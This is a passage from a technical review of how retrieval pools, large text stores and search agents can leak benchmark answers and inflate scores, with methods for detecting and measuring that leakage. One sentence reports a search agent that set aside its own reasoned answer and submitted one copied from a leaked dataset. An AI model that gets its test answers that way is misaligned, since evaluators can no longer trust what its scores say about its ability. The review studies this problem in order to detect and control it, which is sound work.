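| Llama 2-7B | 79.0 | 69.6 | 50.5 | 28.2 |
| Llama 2-13B | 77.4 | 78.9 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| Llama 2-70B | 73.5 | 67.1 | 53.4 | 55.9 |

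The smallest model lost more than twice as many points on complex problems as on simple ones. The largest model lost points only on simple problems and gained slightly on complex ones. Scores varied by several points between runs, which could explain that gain.

Newer models were not evaluated on this test, but they were evaluated on a similar logic test with distracting facts in the demonstrations. On its hardest level, altering all the demonstrations lowered Llama 3.1-8B's score from 57.8% to 51.9%, and Qwen3.5-27B's only from 87.1% to 86.6%. Large recent models may therefore be much better at ignoring irrelevant details in a demonstration. This result doesn't show whether they can detect when a whole method no longer applies, which is what a hard alteration tests.

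### Copying or learning a technique

Retrieved solutions help more on easy problems, possibly because the pool contains more close matches for the model to copy. The techniques in easy problems may also be easier to transfer, because a short solution with one idea is simpler to follow and adapt than a long one with several. Either explanation would account for the gains on bronze and silver USACO problems, so we can't use those gains to determine which is right.

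An altered problem can separate them, because copying and adapting lead to different results. Suppose the original and its solution are in the prompt:

| What the model does | Original problem | Simple alteration | Hard alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the old answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Repeats the old method without checking it | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Checks the method and adapts it | Right | Right | Often right |

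Copying answers can't explain the gain on simple alterations in MATH-Perturb, since the old answer is always wrong there. Models could have made most of that gain by repeating the old method. That method fails on hard alterations, so to improve on those, the models must also have taken something more general from the solution, such as a useful formula or a way to set up the problem.

However, the gap between 14.2 and 4.7 points does not measure only blind repetition, because the hard alterations are also harder to solve. Every model scored lower on them even without a demonstration. A fairer comparison would add a third kind of demonstration, a different problem solved by the method that the hard alteration needs. If that raised scores by about 14 points, it would show that the models can apply a suitable method to a hard problem, and that the original helped little because its method was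 unsuitable.

Whether repeating a method counts as leakage depends on how much work is left for the model. In mathematics, the model still has to redo the calculation with the new numbers, so the answer is more than a trivial edit of the old one. In programming, the computer does the calculation, so if a new contest problem differs from an old one only in a limit or a constant, changing one line of the old program may be enough to pass every hidden test. That would be a close match, like a knowledge-base query that needs only a new entity.

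The same approach would work for the USACO problems that GPT-4 solved only with retrieval. For each problem, a problem-setter could write one version that the retrieved program solves after a small edit, and another with the same story that needs a different algorithm. Testing GPT-4 on each version, once with the retrieved solution and once with a random one, would show how much of the gain depends on reusing the program.

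## Large text collections and web search as sources of answers

The pools discussed so far were sets of solved examples, usually a training split. Many systems search something much larger, such as a copy of part of the web, a store of worked solutions or the live internet, and give the model whatever they find. People copy and discuss benchmark questions online, so a search can return a page with the test question and its answer, even though nobody built the collection for that benchmark. Such a page works much like a demonstration that closely matches the test item.

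### RETRO's overlap curve

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a model gains from this kind of overlap. The paper's model, RETRO, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. As it reads, it looks up similar passages in a database of 1.75 trillion tokens and takes them in through extra network layers.

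To plot loss against overlap, they took four steps:

1. Cut the test text into chunks of m tokens, where m is at most 64.
2. Find the ten most similar passages in the training data for each chunk.
3. Find the longest run of tokens, s, that the chunk shares with any of those passages, and compute r = s/m.
4. Compute the loss only on chunks where r is at most α, and repeat for different values of α.

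This gives the ordinary score at α = 1, and at α = 12.5% it covers only chunks that share fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their neighbours. The more steeply loss falls as α rises, the more the model is exploiting overlap.

On web pages and Wikipedia articles, the loss fell as α rose for both RETRO and an ordinary model without retrieval. It fell faster for RETRO, which could copy from the retrieved passage instead of relying only on what it had memorised. RETRO still had the lower loss at the strictest setting, and also on Wikipedia articles that people had written or heavily edited after the database was complete. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that leakage explained only a modest part of RETRO's gains.

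Leakage probably explains much more of the result on Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model's prediction is spread across, was 22.96 without retrieval, 14.95 with a tenth of the database and 3.92 with all of it. Borgeaud and colleagues had removed the test articles from their copy of Wikipedia, along with any document very similar to a test document. They attribute part of the drop to 3.92 to partial overlaps that this filter missed. For instance, a web page that quotes three paragraphs of an article isn't similar enough as a whole to be removed.

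### Atlas and MMLU

Atlas, a retrieval model from 2022 with 11 billion parameters, searched Wikipedia and a collection of web pages to answer MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Its developers looked for retrieved passages that shared a run of words at least three-quarters as long as the question, and checked them by hand. They estimated that 2.8% of the questions had leaked from the web pages. When they removed the suspect passages and ran the model again, the score fell from 56.4% to 55.8%.

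If the leaked questions account for the whole drop, each leaked passage raised accuracy on its question by about 21 points. Perfect copying would have added about 44 points on questions of average difficulty, so Atlas seems to have achieved roughly half of the possible gain. Passages that helped legitimately were much more common than leaked ones. Among 50 correctly answered questions that the developers inspected, 13 had a passage that plainly stated the necessary facts, and one had a passage containing the question and its answer word for word.

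### Filtering a store of 380 billion words

In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a much larger store from web pages, textbooks, academic papers, mathematics sites and forums. Retrieval from it raised Llama 3.1-8B's score from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and from 46.9% to 55.9% on MATH.

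Before running these tests, they removed every paragraph whose 13-gram Jaccard similarity to a test question was above 70%. A 13-gram is a run of 13 consecutive words. If A is the set of 13-grams in the question and B the set in the paragraph, then:

J = (number of 13-grams in both A and B) / (number in A or B or both)

This rule removes bare copies of a question, but it can miss a copy that comes with its answer. A 40-word question has 28 different 13-grams. If a paragraph repeats the question and adds a 60-word explanation, the paragraph has 88 13-grams, and J is 28/88, or 0.32, which is well below the threshold, so the paragraph stays in the store. Changing one word in the middle of the question also breaks 13 of the 28 13-grams, which lowers J to 0.37 even if the paragraph contains nothing else.

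Filtering out overlapping text didn't always lower scores. Across eight of the individual sources, scores fell slightly on MMLU, MMLU Pro and AGI Eval (a set of standardised exam questions), rose slightly on GPQA and rose considerably on MATH. Lyu, Duan and colleagues suspect that repeated text in the retrieved passages had disrupted the model's step-by-step reasoning.

They used a stricter rule when they replaced the store with Google Search. They blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets, and removed any paragraph that shared even one 13-gram with the question. The percentages of correct answers were:

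| Benchmark | No retrieval | Google, unfiltered | Google, filtered | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 62% |
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 46.4 | 42.8 | 55% |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 41% |

The filter lowered scores by at most 3.6 points, but on MMLU and MMLU Pro the drop was more than half of the gain from search. The GPQA difference is only about six questions and could be chance.

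These losses may overstate or understate the true inflation. The strict rule also removes legitimate pages, such as one that quotes the same legal passage as an exam question. But it works paragraph by paragraph, so it can delete a question and leave the explanation below it. The unfiltered search also missed some leaks, because sites such as Quizlet, which hosts flashcards, block automated visitors.

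Lyu, Duan and colleagues found that their own store matched or beat Google, but the two had different filters. This difference doesn't fully explain the store's lead, since it also beat unfiltered Google results on MMLU and MMLU Pro. Some of the lead could still come from copies that the 70% rule let through.

At least some of the help was legitimate. One GPQA question asks about hydrogen atoms in their second excited state in the atmosphere of Sirius, and the store supplied a solved problem about the first excited state. The model still had to adapt the method and redo the calculation, as with the simple alterations in MATH-Perturb.

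### Retrieving another model's reasoning

A store of worked solutions is closer to an ordinary demonstration pool. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, collected the reasoning that an older Google model had written while solving 59,000 problems, about 90% of them in mathematics. For each test question, they retrieved the three most relevant pieces. They also tried versions that a small model had rewritten as key ideas or as lists of likely mistakes. The table gives the percentages correct on the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest:

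| Retrieved material | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Passages from the 380-billion-word store | 88.3 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| Final answers without the reasoning | 81.7 | 83.3 | 68.3 |
| Pieces of the original reasoning | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Reasoning rewritten as key ideas | 88.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Reasoning rewritten as likely mistakes | 93.3 | 81.7 | 76.7 |

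The choice of contest is the best safeguard against leakage here, because its problems are newer than the collections used to build the store. The store can't contain these problems, but it could contain similar older ones.

The second safeguard is a 13-gram Jaccard filter with a threshold of 0.05, which removed about 1.8% of the data. The threshold is far lower than 70%, but the filter's strength depends on the length of the text. The full pieces of reasoning average 1,641 words, so if one repeated a 40-word question exactly, the Jaccard similarity would be only about 0.017 and the filter would keep it. The filter would catch the copy if it compared the question with the original problem alone, but the paper doesn't specify which text it compared. This matters more for GPQA, which dates from 2023, than for the new contest problems.

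After filtering, no retrieved text exceeded the threshold, but many still had high embedding similarity to the test questions. Arabzadeh and colleagues consider this normal, because a search is supposed to find related problems. The same encoder was used to select the texts and to measure their similarity, so they were bound to score well. But thoroughly reworded test questions would also have high embedding similarity and no shared 13-grams, and ELI5 showed that a word-based filter can miss many such rewordings.

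Other results suggest that leaked answers contributed little to the AIME gains. Three different models solved the same 59,000 problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 80.0% with one model's reasoning, 68.3% with another's and 45.0% with the third's. All three sets contained the same problems, and so the same close matches. If copying had produced the gain, the scores should have been much closer, unless two of the models had got many of the matching problems wrong.

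Part of Gemini's 27-point gain may have come from finishing more of its responses. On one problem, it failed all eight attempts without retrieval because each response stopped mid-sentence. With retrieved advice about other set theory problems, it succeeded on seven of eight. Five points in the table is only three problems, so small differences mean little. There are no scores from the unfiltered store, so the effect of the filter is unknown.

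### Agents that find the benchmark online

Search agents choose their own queries and decide which pages to open. Han, Mankikar and colleagues, in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three agents from the search company Perplexity in May and June 2025. They counted how often an agent retrieved a Hugging Face page whose address contained the benchmark's name:

| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
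|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert questions, and SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer to an HLE question, then found a different answer in a copy of the dataset and submitted that instead.

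The count is approximate because it misses leaks on every other site and doesn't confirm that the page displayed the relevant question. For HLE, the program searched for the letters "hle", which would also match a Hugging Face address containing "athlete".

On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the affected questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20 points higher. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on the affected questions. The affected questions might have been easier or harder than the rest, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points, although the agents could still search other sites.

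Only 3.4% of HLE questions are affected, so a 15-point drop on those questions lowers the overall score by about half a point. That is small compared with the benefit of search itself, which roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's HLE score.

Leaks may also come from sites other than Hugging Face. When the researchers limited the search to pages published before each benchmark's release, scores fell on HLE and SimpleQA. Later pages had evidently helped, and some may have discussed the test questions. However, many pages lack the information the date filter needs, so it may also have excluded useful older pages.

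### Medical questions on exam websites

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined what the retrieved pages contained. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent with 30 billion parameters, on six sets of medical and scientific questions. A language model then judged whether each page contained both the exact question and its answer. On a sample that people had labelled, it found 83% of such pages and raised no false alarms. Combining the groups in their results gives:

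| Benchmark | Questions | Agent found the answer | Score without search | Score with search | Score where it found the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5 | 87.3 | 94.9 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.6 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2 | 76.2 | 88.9 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0 | 91.3 | 97.1 |
| HLE (149 questions) | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4 | 24.8 | 100 |
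| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5 | 40.6 | 73.9 |

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams and appear on many revision sites. Some of those sites list the answer options in a different order, which misled the agent at first, though it often corrected itself a step or two later.

Wang and colleagues estimate that scores on the HLE questions were inflated by up to 4%. That figure matches the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions whose search results included no suspicious web address. But an address could count as suspicious just because it contained a word such as "quiz" or "test". The agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points to its score.

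Inflation on MedMCQA was probably larger. The agent found the answer to 24.3% of the questions and scored 94.9% on them, compared with about 85% on the rest. If it would have scored 85% on both groups without the leaks, inflation was 0.243 × (94.9 − 85), or about 2.4 points. But that assumption may be too high, because an agent is more likely to find a leaked answer during a long search, and long searches probably mean hard questions. The agent scored only 62% on questions where it found the wording but no answer. Using 62% instead of 85% gives inflation of about 8 points, more than half of the 15 points that search added. Only a rerun with the pages blocked, as in Han and colleagues' test, could narrow the range.

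Leakage also depends on the agent. For 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page that contained both the question and its answer, while Step Deep Research did so for 9. The leaks could hardly raise Gemini's score, because it was already 97% without search. It was 99% with search.

### Difficulty levels

None of these studies breaks down the effect of leakage by difficulty level within a benchmark. RETRO's curve sorts text by overlap, a kind of novelty, but ordinary text has no levels of complexity. The Atlas estimate covers MMLU as a whole. MATH has five levels and AIME problems generally get harder towards the end of each paper, but the retrieval studies give only one score per benchmark. Han and colleagues report separate scores for HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA but don't divide any of them into levels.

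Wang and colleagues say that agents exceed 95% accuracy once they find the answer, regardless of difficulty. But on MedXpertQA, the agent got only 17 of the 23 questions right when it had found the answer. They also compare whole benchmarks, which differ in age, source and number of options as well as difficulty. For MedMCQA and the MMLU questions, they left out the shortest half because those were more likely to need only recall, so the simplest items are missing. This evidence can't show whether leaks from the web help more with easy or hard questions.

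### What evaluators block

The builders of HLE and GPQA restrict access to their datasets on Hugging Face, but other users have posted open copies. Many builders also include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers recognise the dataset and exclude it from training. Han and colleagues found copies with the string cut out. They asked for several HLE copies to be removed or restricted.

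Lyu, Duan and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, which stops the most obvious leaks but would do little to protect MedMCQA. Han and colleagues therefore recommend combining several filters and checking the pages that agents retrieve. Perplexity lets evaluators block sites and set date limits, but the other companies' search tools offered too few controls to run the same experiments.

Wang and colleagues propose giving every agent the same closed collection to search, but a closed collection can still overlap with a benchmark. Valyu, an agent that searches selected professional sources, found none of the 100 MedQA answers. On 100 questions from PubMedQA, which come from medical abstracts in the PubMed database, its leakage rate was 65% or 78% (the paper gives both figures), because Valyu can search that database. It is debatable whether this counts as leakage, since PubMedQA normally supplies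 the abstract with the question.

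## How to detect and control the effect

Blocking websites removes some leaks, but a benchmark builder still needs to know how much the remaining leaks raise a score. With a pool of solved examples, the builder can measure this by doing a few extra runs over the same test items. Experiments in earlier sections used most of the steps, but none combined them all.

### Measuring inflation

1. Run the model with no demonstrations (zero-shot), with random demonstrations and with retrieved ones. Use the same number of demonstrations in the last two conditions, and average the random one over several draws.
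2. Run a nearest-neighbour baseline with the same pool and the same search, as Lewis and colleagues did for factual questions.
3. Record how similar each test item is to its closest pool item. Within each difficulty level, sort the items into bands by that similarity and compute the retrieval gain for each band.
4. For each test item, remove every pool item above a chosen similarity, fill the gaps in the prompt with the next most similar examples, and run the model again.
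5. Compare the retrieved scores before and after the removal, item by item, and report the change at each level with a paired confidence interval.

The zero-shot run separates the help that any example gives, such as showing the answer format, from the help that depends on the example's similarity to the test question. The baseline roughly estimates the score that copying alone could reach.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching very large text collections, sorts test items into three bands. It cuts each item into overlapping 50-character strings and computes the share found in the collection. An item is clean if the share is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. A builder could compute the same share against the pool, though this would miss reworded copies.

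Here is an invented benchmark of 1,000 items. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Level | Items | Zero-shot | Random | Retrieved | Nearest neighbour | Retrieved, matches removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 64.0 |
| Medium | 300 | 36.0 | 45.0 | 56.0 | 15.0 | 49.0 |
| Hard | 200 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 41.0 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 21.1 | 53.5 |

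The retrieval gain is 12 points overall, and 15, 11 and 6 points at the three levels. After the removal, retrieved demonstrations still beat random ones by 4 points at every level. The other 8 points are inflation. Sorting the items by similarity shows where it comes from:

| Level | Items with a close match | Retrieval gain on those | Retrieval gain on the rest | Inflation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
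| Easy | 200 | 32.5 | 3.3 | 11.0 | 8.0 to 14.0 |
| Medium | 60 | 40.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 3.7 to 10.3 |
| Hard | 10 | 50.0 | 3.7 | 2.0 | −0.4 to 4.4 |
| All | 270 | 34.8 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 6.1 to 9.9 |

A close match helps most on hard items, which the model would otherwise usually fail, but the hard level has the least inflation because only 10 of its 200 items have a match. Applied level by level, the accounting formula gives 8.5 points of inflation, slightly more than the rerun gives. This estimate is too high because items that lost their match still gained 5.2 points from their next-best neighbours, compared with 3.6 for the other items.

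The intervals depend only on items whose result changed. At the easy level, 60 items went from right to wrong after the removal and 5 went from wrong to right. If b and c are these two counts and n is the number of items, then:

change = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The 95% interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 11.0 ± 3.0 points. At the medium level, 24 items changed one way and 3 the other, which gives 7.0 ± 3.3. Ignoring the pairing, as if the two runs had used different items, would widen this to 7.0 ± 8.0, and the builder might wrongly conclude that there was no effect. At the hard level, only 5 items changed one way and 1 the other. These counts are too small for the formula to be reliable, so an exact test would be better.

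Another option is to compute the interval with a bootstrap. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) did this by resampling test tasks in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, a study of how AI agents learn. For the retrieval comparison, each resampled item should keep its results from both runs. If many items share a template, the builder should resample whole templates, because a model tends to get such items right or wrong together, and resampling them individually would make the interval too narrow.

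Two further checks take little effort. Items without a close match get the same prompt in both retrieved runs, so any change in their results shows how much the model's answers vary by chance. The invented example assumes no such variation. The builder can also delete the nearest neighbour of each of these unmatched items. If their score barely falls, losing one good example does little harm by itself, and the larger fall on matched items probably comes from losing the answer.

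A high threshold leaves rewordings in the pool, and a low one removes useful examples that contain no answer. This choice affects the result, so it is worth repeating the removal at several thresholds.

### When easy items gain most

The first five columns of the invented scores are not enough to show that the easy level has the most inflation. If removing the matches had left scores of 74%, 55% and 36% instead, the retrieval gains would still be 15, 11 and 6 points, but nearly all of each gain would be legitimate.

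Easy items might gain more even without a leak. Their solutions may be simpler to adapt, as with the USACO problems, and they are often more numerous, so the search has more relevant examples to choose from. Larger gains on hard items don't prove that the pool is clean, since a leak can go unnoticed when scores on easy items are already high.

The rerun still leaves some doubt, because removing a solved example takes away both its answer and its method, and the model may have legitimately learned the method. To check for copying, the builder can take items whose nearest neighbour looks almost the same but has a different answer, and count how often the model gives the neighbour's answer with and without that neighbour in the prompt. A model that copies will make this mistake more often when the neighbour is present. A more direct test is to give a true duplicate a wrong answer, as Lyu and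 colleagues did with customer reviews.

### Comparing filters

The procedure depends on finding close matches. Exact matching would have found none of the repeated questions in Natural Questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models, describes an n-gram filter that matches runs of eight tokens and notes that it will miss paraphrased or translated items. Embedding filters can find some of these, and a model judge can be used to check whether one text gives away the answer to the other.

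Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, measured the errors of a filter based on text alone. They were collecting training data for reasoning models and discarded any question that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test question, or whose character similarity to one was at least 75%. They defined the similarity as:

similarity = 100 × (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer text)

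The longest common subsequence is the longest series of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side. The filter was tested on questions from three benchmarks. Some were left unchanged, while others were placed inside longer requests, rewritten with synonyms and equivalent expressions, or reformatted. The filter missed 12 of 3,092 contaminated questions, or 0.4%, and discarded 1.4% of 3,000 clean ones.

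Those rates are probably better than a benchmark builder would get. Guha and colleagues tuned the filter on this same collection, and their alterations were mild and included no translations. They also wrote the clean questions from scratch, while the clean items in a real pool come from the same dataset as the test items and share much of their phrasing.

The two rules also work differently on short questions. "Who plays max voice in a goofy movie" has fewer than 13 tokens, so the 13-token rule can never flag it. The character rule flags its duplicate, which has "does" instead of "plays", because the two questions share 32 of 36 characters in order, a similarity of 89%.

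NVIDIA used much harsher alterations. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), its researchers took the questions of GPQA Diamond and of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and altered them in 13 ways at four strengths. The alterations ranged from changed letter case to paraphrase, translation and rewriting in more general terms. As clean items, they used 12,763 questions from other benchmarks on similar subjects. They set the thresholds of the two simpler filters so that neither flagged a clean item:

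| Filter | Altered Terminal-Bench tasks found | Altered GPQA questions found | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of 8 or 13 words | 26.3% | about a quarter | 0 |
| Embedding similarity of 0.85 or more | 61.2% | about half | 0 |
| Model judge | 87.5% | 79.1% | 1 |

A text-based filter found nearly everything in one test and only about a quarter in the other. The filters were not identical, but most of the difference in results probably comes from the alterations. A published error rate is therefore of little use without a description of what the filter had to find.

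Using all three filters together, NVIDIA's researchers found 97.2% of the paraphrased Terminal-Bench tasks and 93.2% of the paraphrased GPQA questions. They found 94.7% and 79.4% of the translated versions, and the judge caught almost all of these. They found the smallest share of questions with many words deleted (67.1% and 55.3%), but some of those no longer identified the original question, so missing them may not matter.

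Translated questions also turned up in NVIDIA's real training data. Several problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, appeared in Chinese. Some also asked for something derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, so an answer of 3/7 would become 10. The two versions share almost no runs of words, but anyone who has seen the Chinese version solved can get the original answer from its solution. In all, the researchers removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09% of the data. The removed samples matched 6% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks the researchers checked, and a quarter of those in MATH-500.

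Their judge assigned each pair one of several labels, including "method leakage" for problems with the same method but different numbers. That description fits many of the disputed cases, such as a knowledge-base query that needs only a new entity. Removing everything the judge flags therefore assumes that those cases are leakage. Removing the matches in stages, as suggested for GrailQA, would be more informative.

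Running a judge on every possible pair takes a lot of compute. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) describes using an embedding search to pick the training items most similar to each test item, then running the judge only on those. NVIDIA uses a more elaborate version of this method. The judge can't catch a match that the search misses.

This weakness matters much less for few-shot prompts, because an example that the search misses does not reach the model. There are also far fewer examples to screen. NVIDIA had to screen about 23 million training samples, whereas 1,000 test items with eight demonstrations each make 8,000 pairs, few enough for a judge to read them all. Each removal brings new examples into the prompts, so the builder has to judge those too and repeat until no matches remain. A method with a different search needs its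 own check because it may retrieve different examples.

A judge is more likely to miss at least one duplicate when a test item has several in the pool. If the judge finds each paraphrase with a probability of 93.2% and misses are independent, the chance of finding all three paraphrases of an item is 0.932³, or 81%. Nearly a fifth of such items would keep at least one copy, so the rerun would underestimate inflation.

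### Preventing close matches when building a benchmark

Several design choices reduce the problem before anyone runs a model:

| Control | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting by template, source or database | Test items with siblings in the pool | Two templates or sources that amount to the same thing |
| Test items newer than the pool | Copies of the test items | New items that follow an old pattern |
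| Altered items | Credit for copying the old answer | Credit for repeating the old method |
| A fixed, published set of demonstrations | Retrieval of any close match | An unrepresentative set |
| Disclosure of the pool size | Misleading comparisons between methods | Close matches themselves |

Splitting a benchmark into training and test sets prevents leakage only if the builder splits by the right unit, such as the query instead of the question in text-to-SQL. For medical images, that unit may be the patient or the hospital. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, examined question sets about microscope slides of tumours, most of them from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive. In one benchmark, 83.1% of the test patients also appeared in the training split. In another, none did, but every hospital that supplied test slides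 had also supplied training slides. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so a simple classifier could often recognise the hospital from a slide's features. A model could therefore pick up on the hospital instead of the disease.

Zhang and colleagues recommend putting all of a hospital's data on the same side of the split. They also want builders to keep part of the test set private and have researchers submit models to a server that limits how often they can submit. Keeping items private stops people from copying them into a pool later, but it doesn't remove matches the split created between private test questions and public training data.

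Strict splits also have a drawback, since a benchmark split by database doesn't test the case where a company retrieves its own past queries. A benchmark builder could keep two test sets, one with familiar templates or databases and one without, and publish a score for each.

Test items newer than the retrieval pool are easy to get when an annual contest or exam supplies them, but the benchmark builder should still search the pool for older problems with the same idea. Once people post the new items online, their newness no longer protects the test against methods that search a pool collected later.

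Altered items take more work because someone has to check that each alteration changes the answer. But they are the only control that lets the builder keep the original in the prompt, as in *MATH-Perturb*, and see what the model does with it.

The easiest control is to give every model the same fixed set of demonstrations. The benchmark's builder publishes, say, eight solved examples, which anyone can check against the test set by hand. Some sets suit a model better than others, so it is safer to publish several and average the scores. This control is a poor choice for comparing retrieval methods, since it leaves them nothing to retrieve.

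For those comparisons, a paper should disclose how many labelled examples the method can consult. NVIDIA's table of scores for its base models gives the number of demonstrations for many benchmarks, such as 8 for GSM8K and 25 for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For a retrieval method, a paper should also give the size of the pool from which the demonstrations are drawn. The version of KB-BINDER that retrieves its demonstrations, for example, would be listed as "40 demonstrations from a pool of 44,337" instead of "40-shot".

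Zhang and colleagues propose similar disclosures for trained models: a list of all training data, its overlap with the benchmark, and separate scores for overlapping and clean items. The separate scores are the most useful for few-shot prompting, because readers can calculate the effect from them. They take almost no extra work to report once someone has identified the matches.

### Separate scores in three audits

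Three studies from 2026 compared scores on overlapping and clean items. All three studied overlap with training data, not with examples in a prompt, so they cannot show how much retrieval raises scores. They do show what can go wrong when breaking scores down by overlap.

Zhang and colleagues ran WSI-LLaVA, a published model that answers questions about tumour slides, on a test set where most of the patients also appeared in its training data. They compared accuracy on those patients with accuracy on the others:

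| Subset | Patients in training data | Other patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy questions | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | +7.5 |
| Endometrial cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | +6.3 |
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | +3.8 |
| Diagnosis questions | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | +3.4 |

The largest difference, 7.5 points, is on microscopy questions, which depend most on fine visual detail. This would be consistent with the model recognising slides it had seen before, but the evidence is very weak. The model answered 9 of the 14 clean microscopy questions correctly, and one more correct answer would have cut the difference to 0.4 points. The 95% interval is about ±27 points, and even for the two cancers together, the largest subset, it is about ±13.

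Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect is uncertain and rely instead on all four differences being positive. They describe the subsets as independent, but the endometrial cases are also part of the combined group, and the question types seem to divide up many of the same items. The four differences are therefore weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. A builder who can rerun the same items with the matches removed avoids this problem, because the comparison doesn't need a separate group of clean items. Doing the same for a trained model would require retraining it.

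A second audit found no effect. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) trained a model on medical questions that each require linking one to three facts, and tested it on 3,675 questions that require two to five. For each test question, they found the longest chain of consecutive facts that also occurred in a training question. Accuracy was 82.0% when no facts were shared and 78.4% when three were, with no clear trend in between. They concluded that the model had learned to combine facts and had not simply memorised chains.

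The drop to 78.4% means little by itself, since only 1% of the test questions, or about 37, shared three facts. Difficulty may also have hidden a benefit from familiarity. The group with the most overlap contains no two-fact questions, because a question can share a chain of three facts only if it needs at least three. If questions that need more facts are harder, that would lower the group's accuracy and could cancel the benefit. Comparing questions that need the same number of facts would settle this, so the procedure sorts items by similarity within each difficulty level, not across the whole benchmark.

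Lee and colleagues checked for leakage by comparing gains across task templates. They trained a small model to carry out tasks on medical records, using worked examples from other software interfaces and practice runs on the test interface. The practice instructions spelled out every operation, so the model only had to learn how to use the interface. The practice runs came from four of the benchmark's ten task templates. If these runs had leaked knowledge of the tasks, practice should have improved the model's scores more on those four templates than on the other six.

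On average, the four practised templates improved only slightly more than the six unpractised ones. Success rose from 5.9% to 42.5% on the practised templates, a gain of 36.6 points, and from 8.6% to 42.6% on the others, a gain of 34.0 points. All six unpractised templates improved, so most of the benefit cannot come from having seen the template.

The gains varied widely around that average, however. The two practised templates that only require looking something up gained 80.5 and 58.2 points, while the two that require changing a record gained 1.4 and 6.9. Lee and colleagues point out that the first two are among the easiest templates in the benchmark and the other two are the hardest. The fairest comparison for the first two is with the three unpractised templates that also only require looking something up, which gained about 35 points on average, half as much as the practised ones.

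Some of that extra gain may be leakage. With practice runs alone, success reached 65.1% on the template that gained most, but 10% or less on the three lookup templates the practice runs didn't cover. But each template has only six or seven test tasks, and the practised ones may have been easier to learn, so the results fit either leakage on easy templates or legitimate learning that works best on them. The researchers could distinguish the two by repeating the training with practice runs from different templates and checking whether the largest gains move to those templates.

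### Allowing for training contamination

The model in all of these comparisons may have been trained on the test items. Such contamination can hide both inflation and a retrieval gain, so a small effect is reassuring only if the model was not trained on those items.

CoDeC, a method that Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues published in 2026, is designed to detect signs of such knowledge. It measures how confidently a model predicts the text of a dataset item, first alone and then after a few other items from the same dataset. On unfamiliar data, the extra items usually raise confidence because they show the model what the data looks like. On memorised data, they tend to lower it, apparently because they disrupt the model's recall. The score is the share of items on which confidence falls. NVIDIA's researchers used CoDeC alongside their filter because it requires only the model's probabilities,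 not the access to training data that a filter needs.

The signal matters for few-shot tests because random demonstrations are items from the same dataset. If a contaminated model does worse with random demonstrations than with none, the lower starting point could make the gain from retrieval look larger. But retrieved demonstrations also come from that dataset and may disrupt recall just as much, in which case the two effects would mostly cancel. A fall in confidence also may not change the model's answer. Still, a lower score with random demonstrations than with none is a reason to check for contamination.

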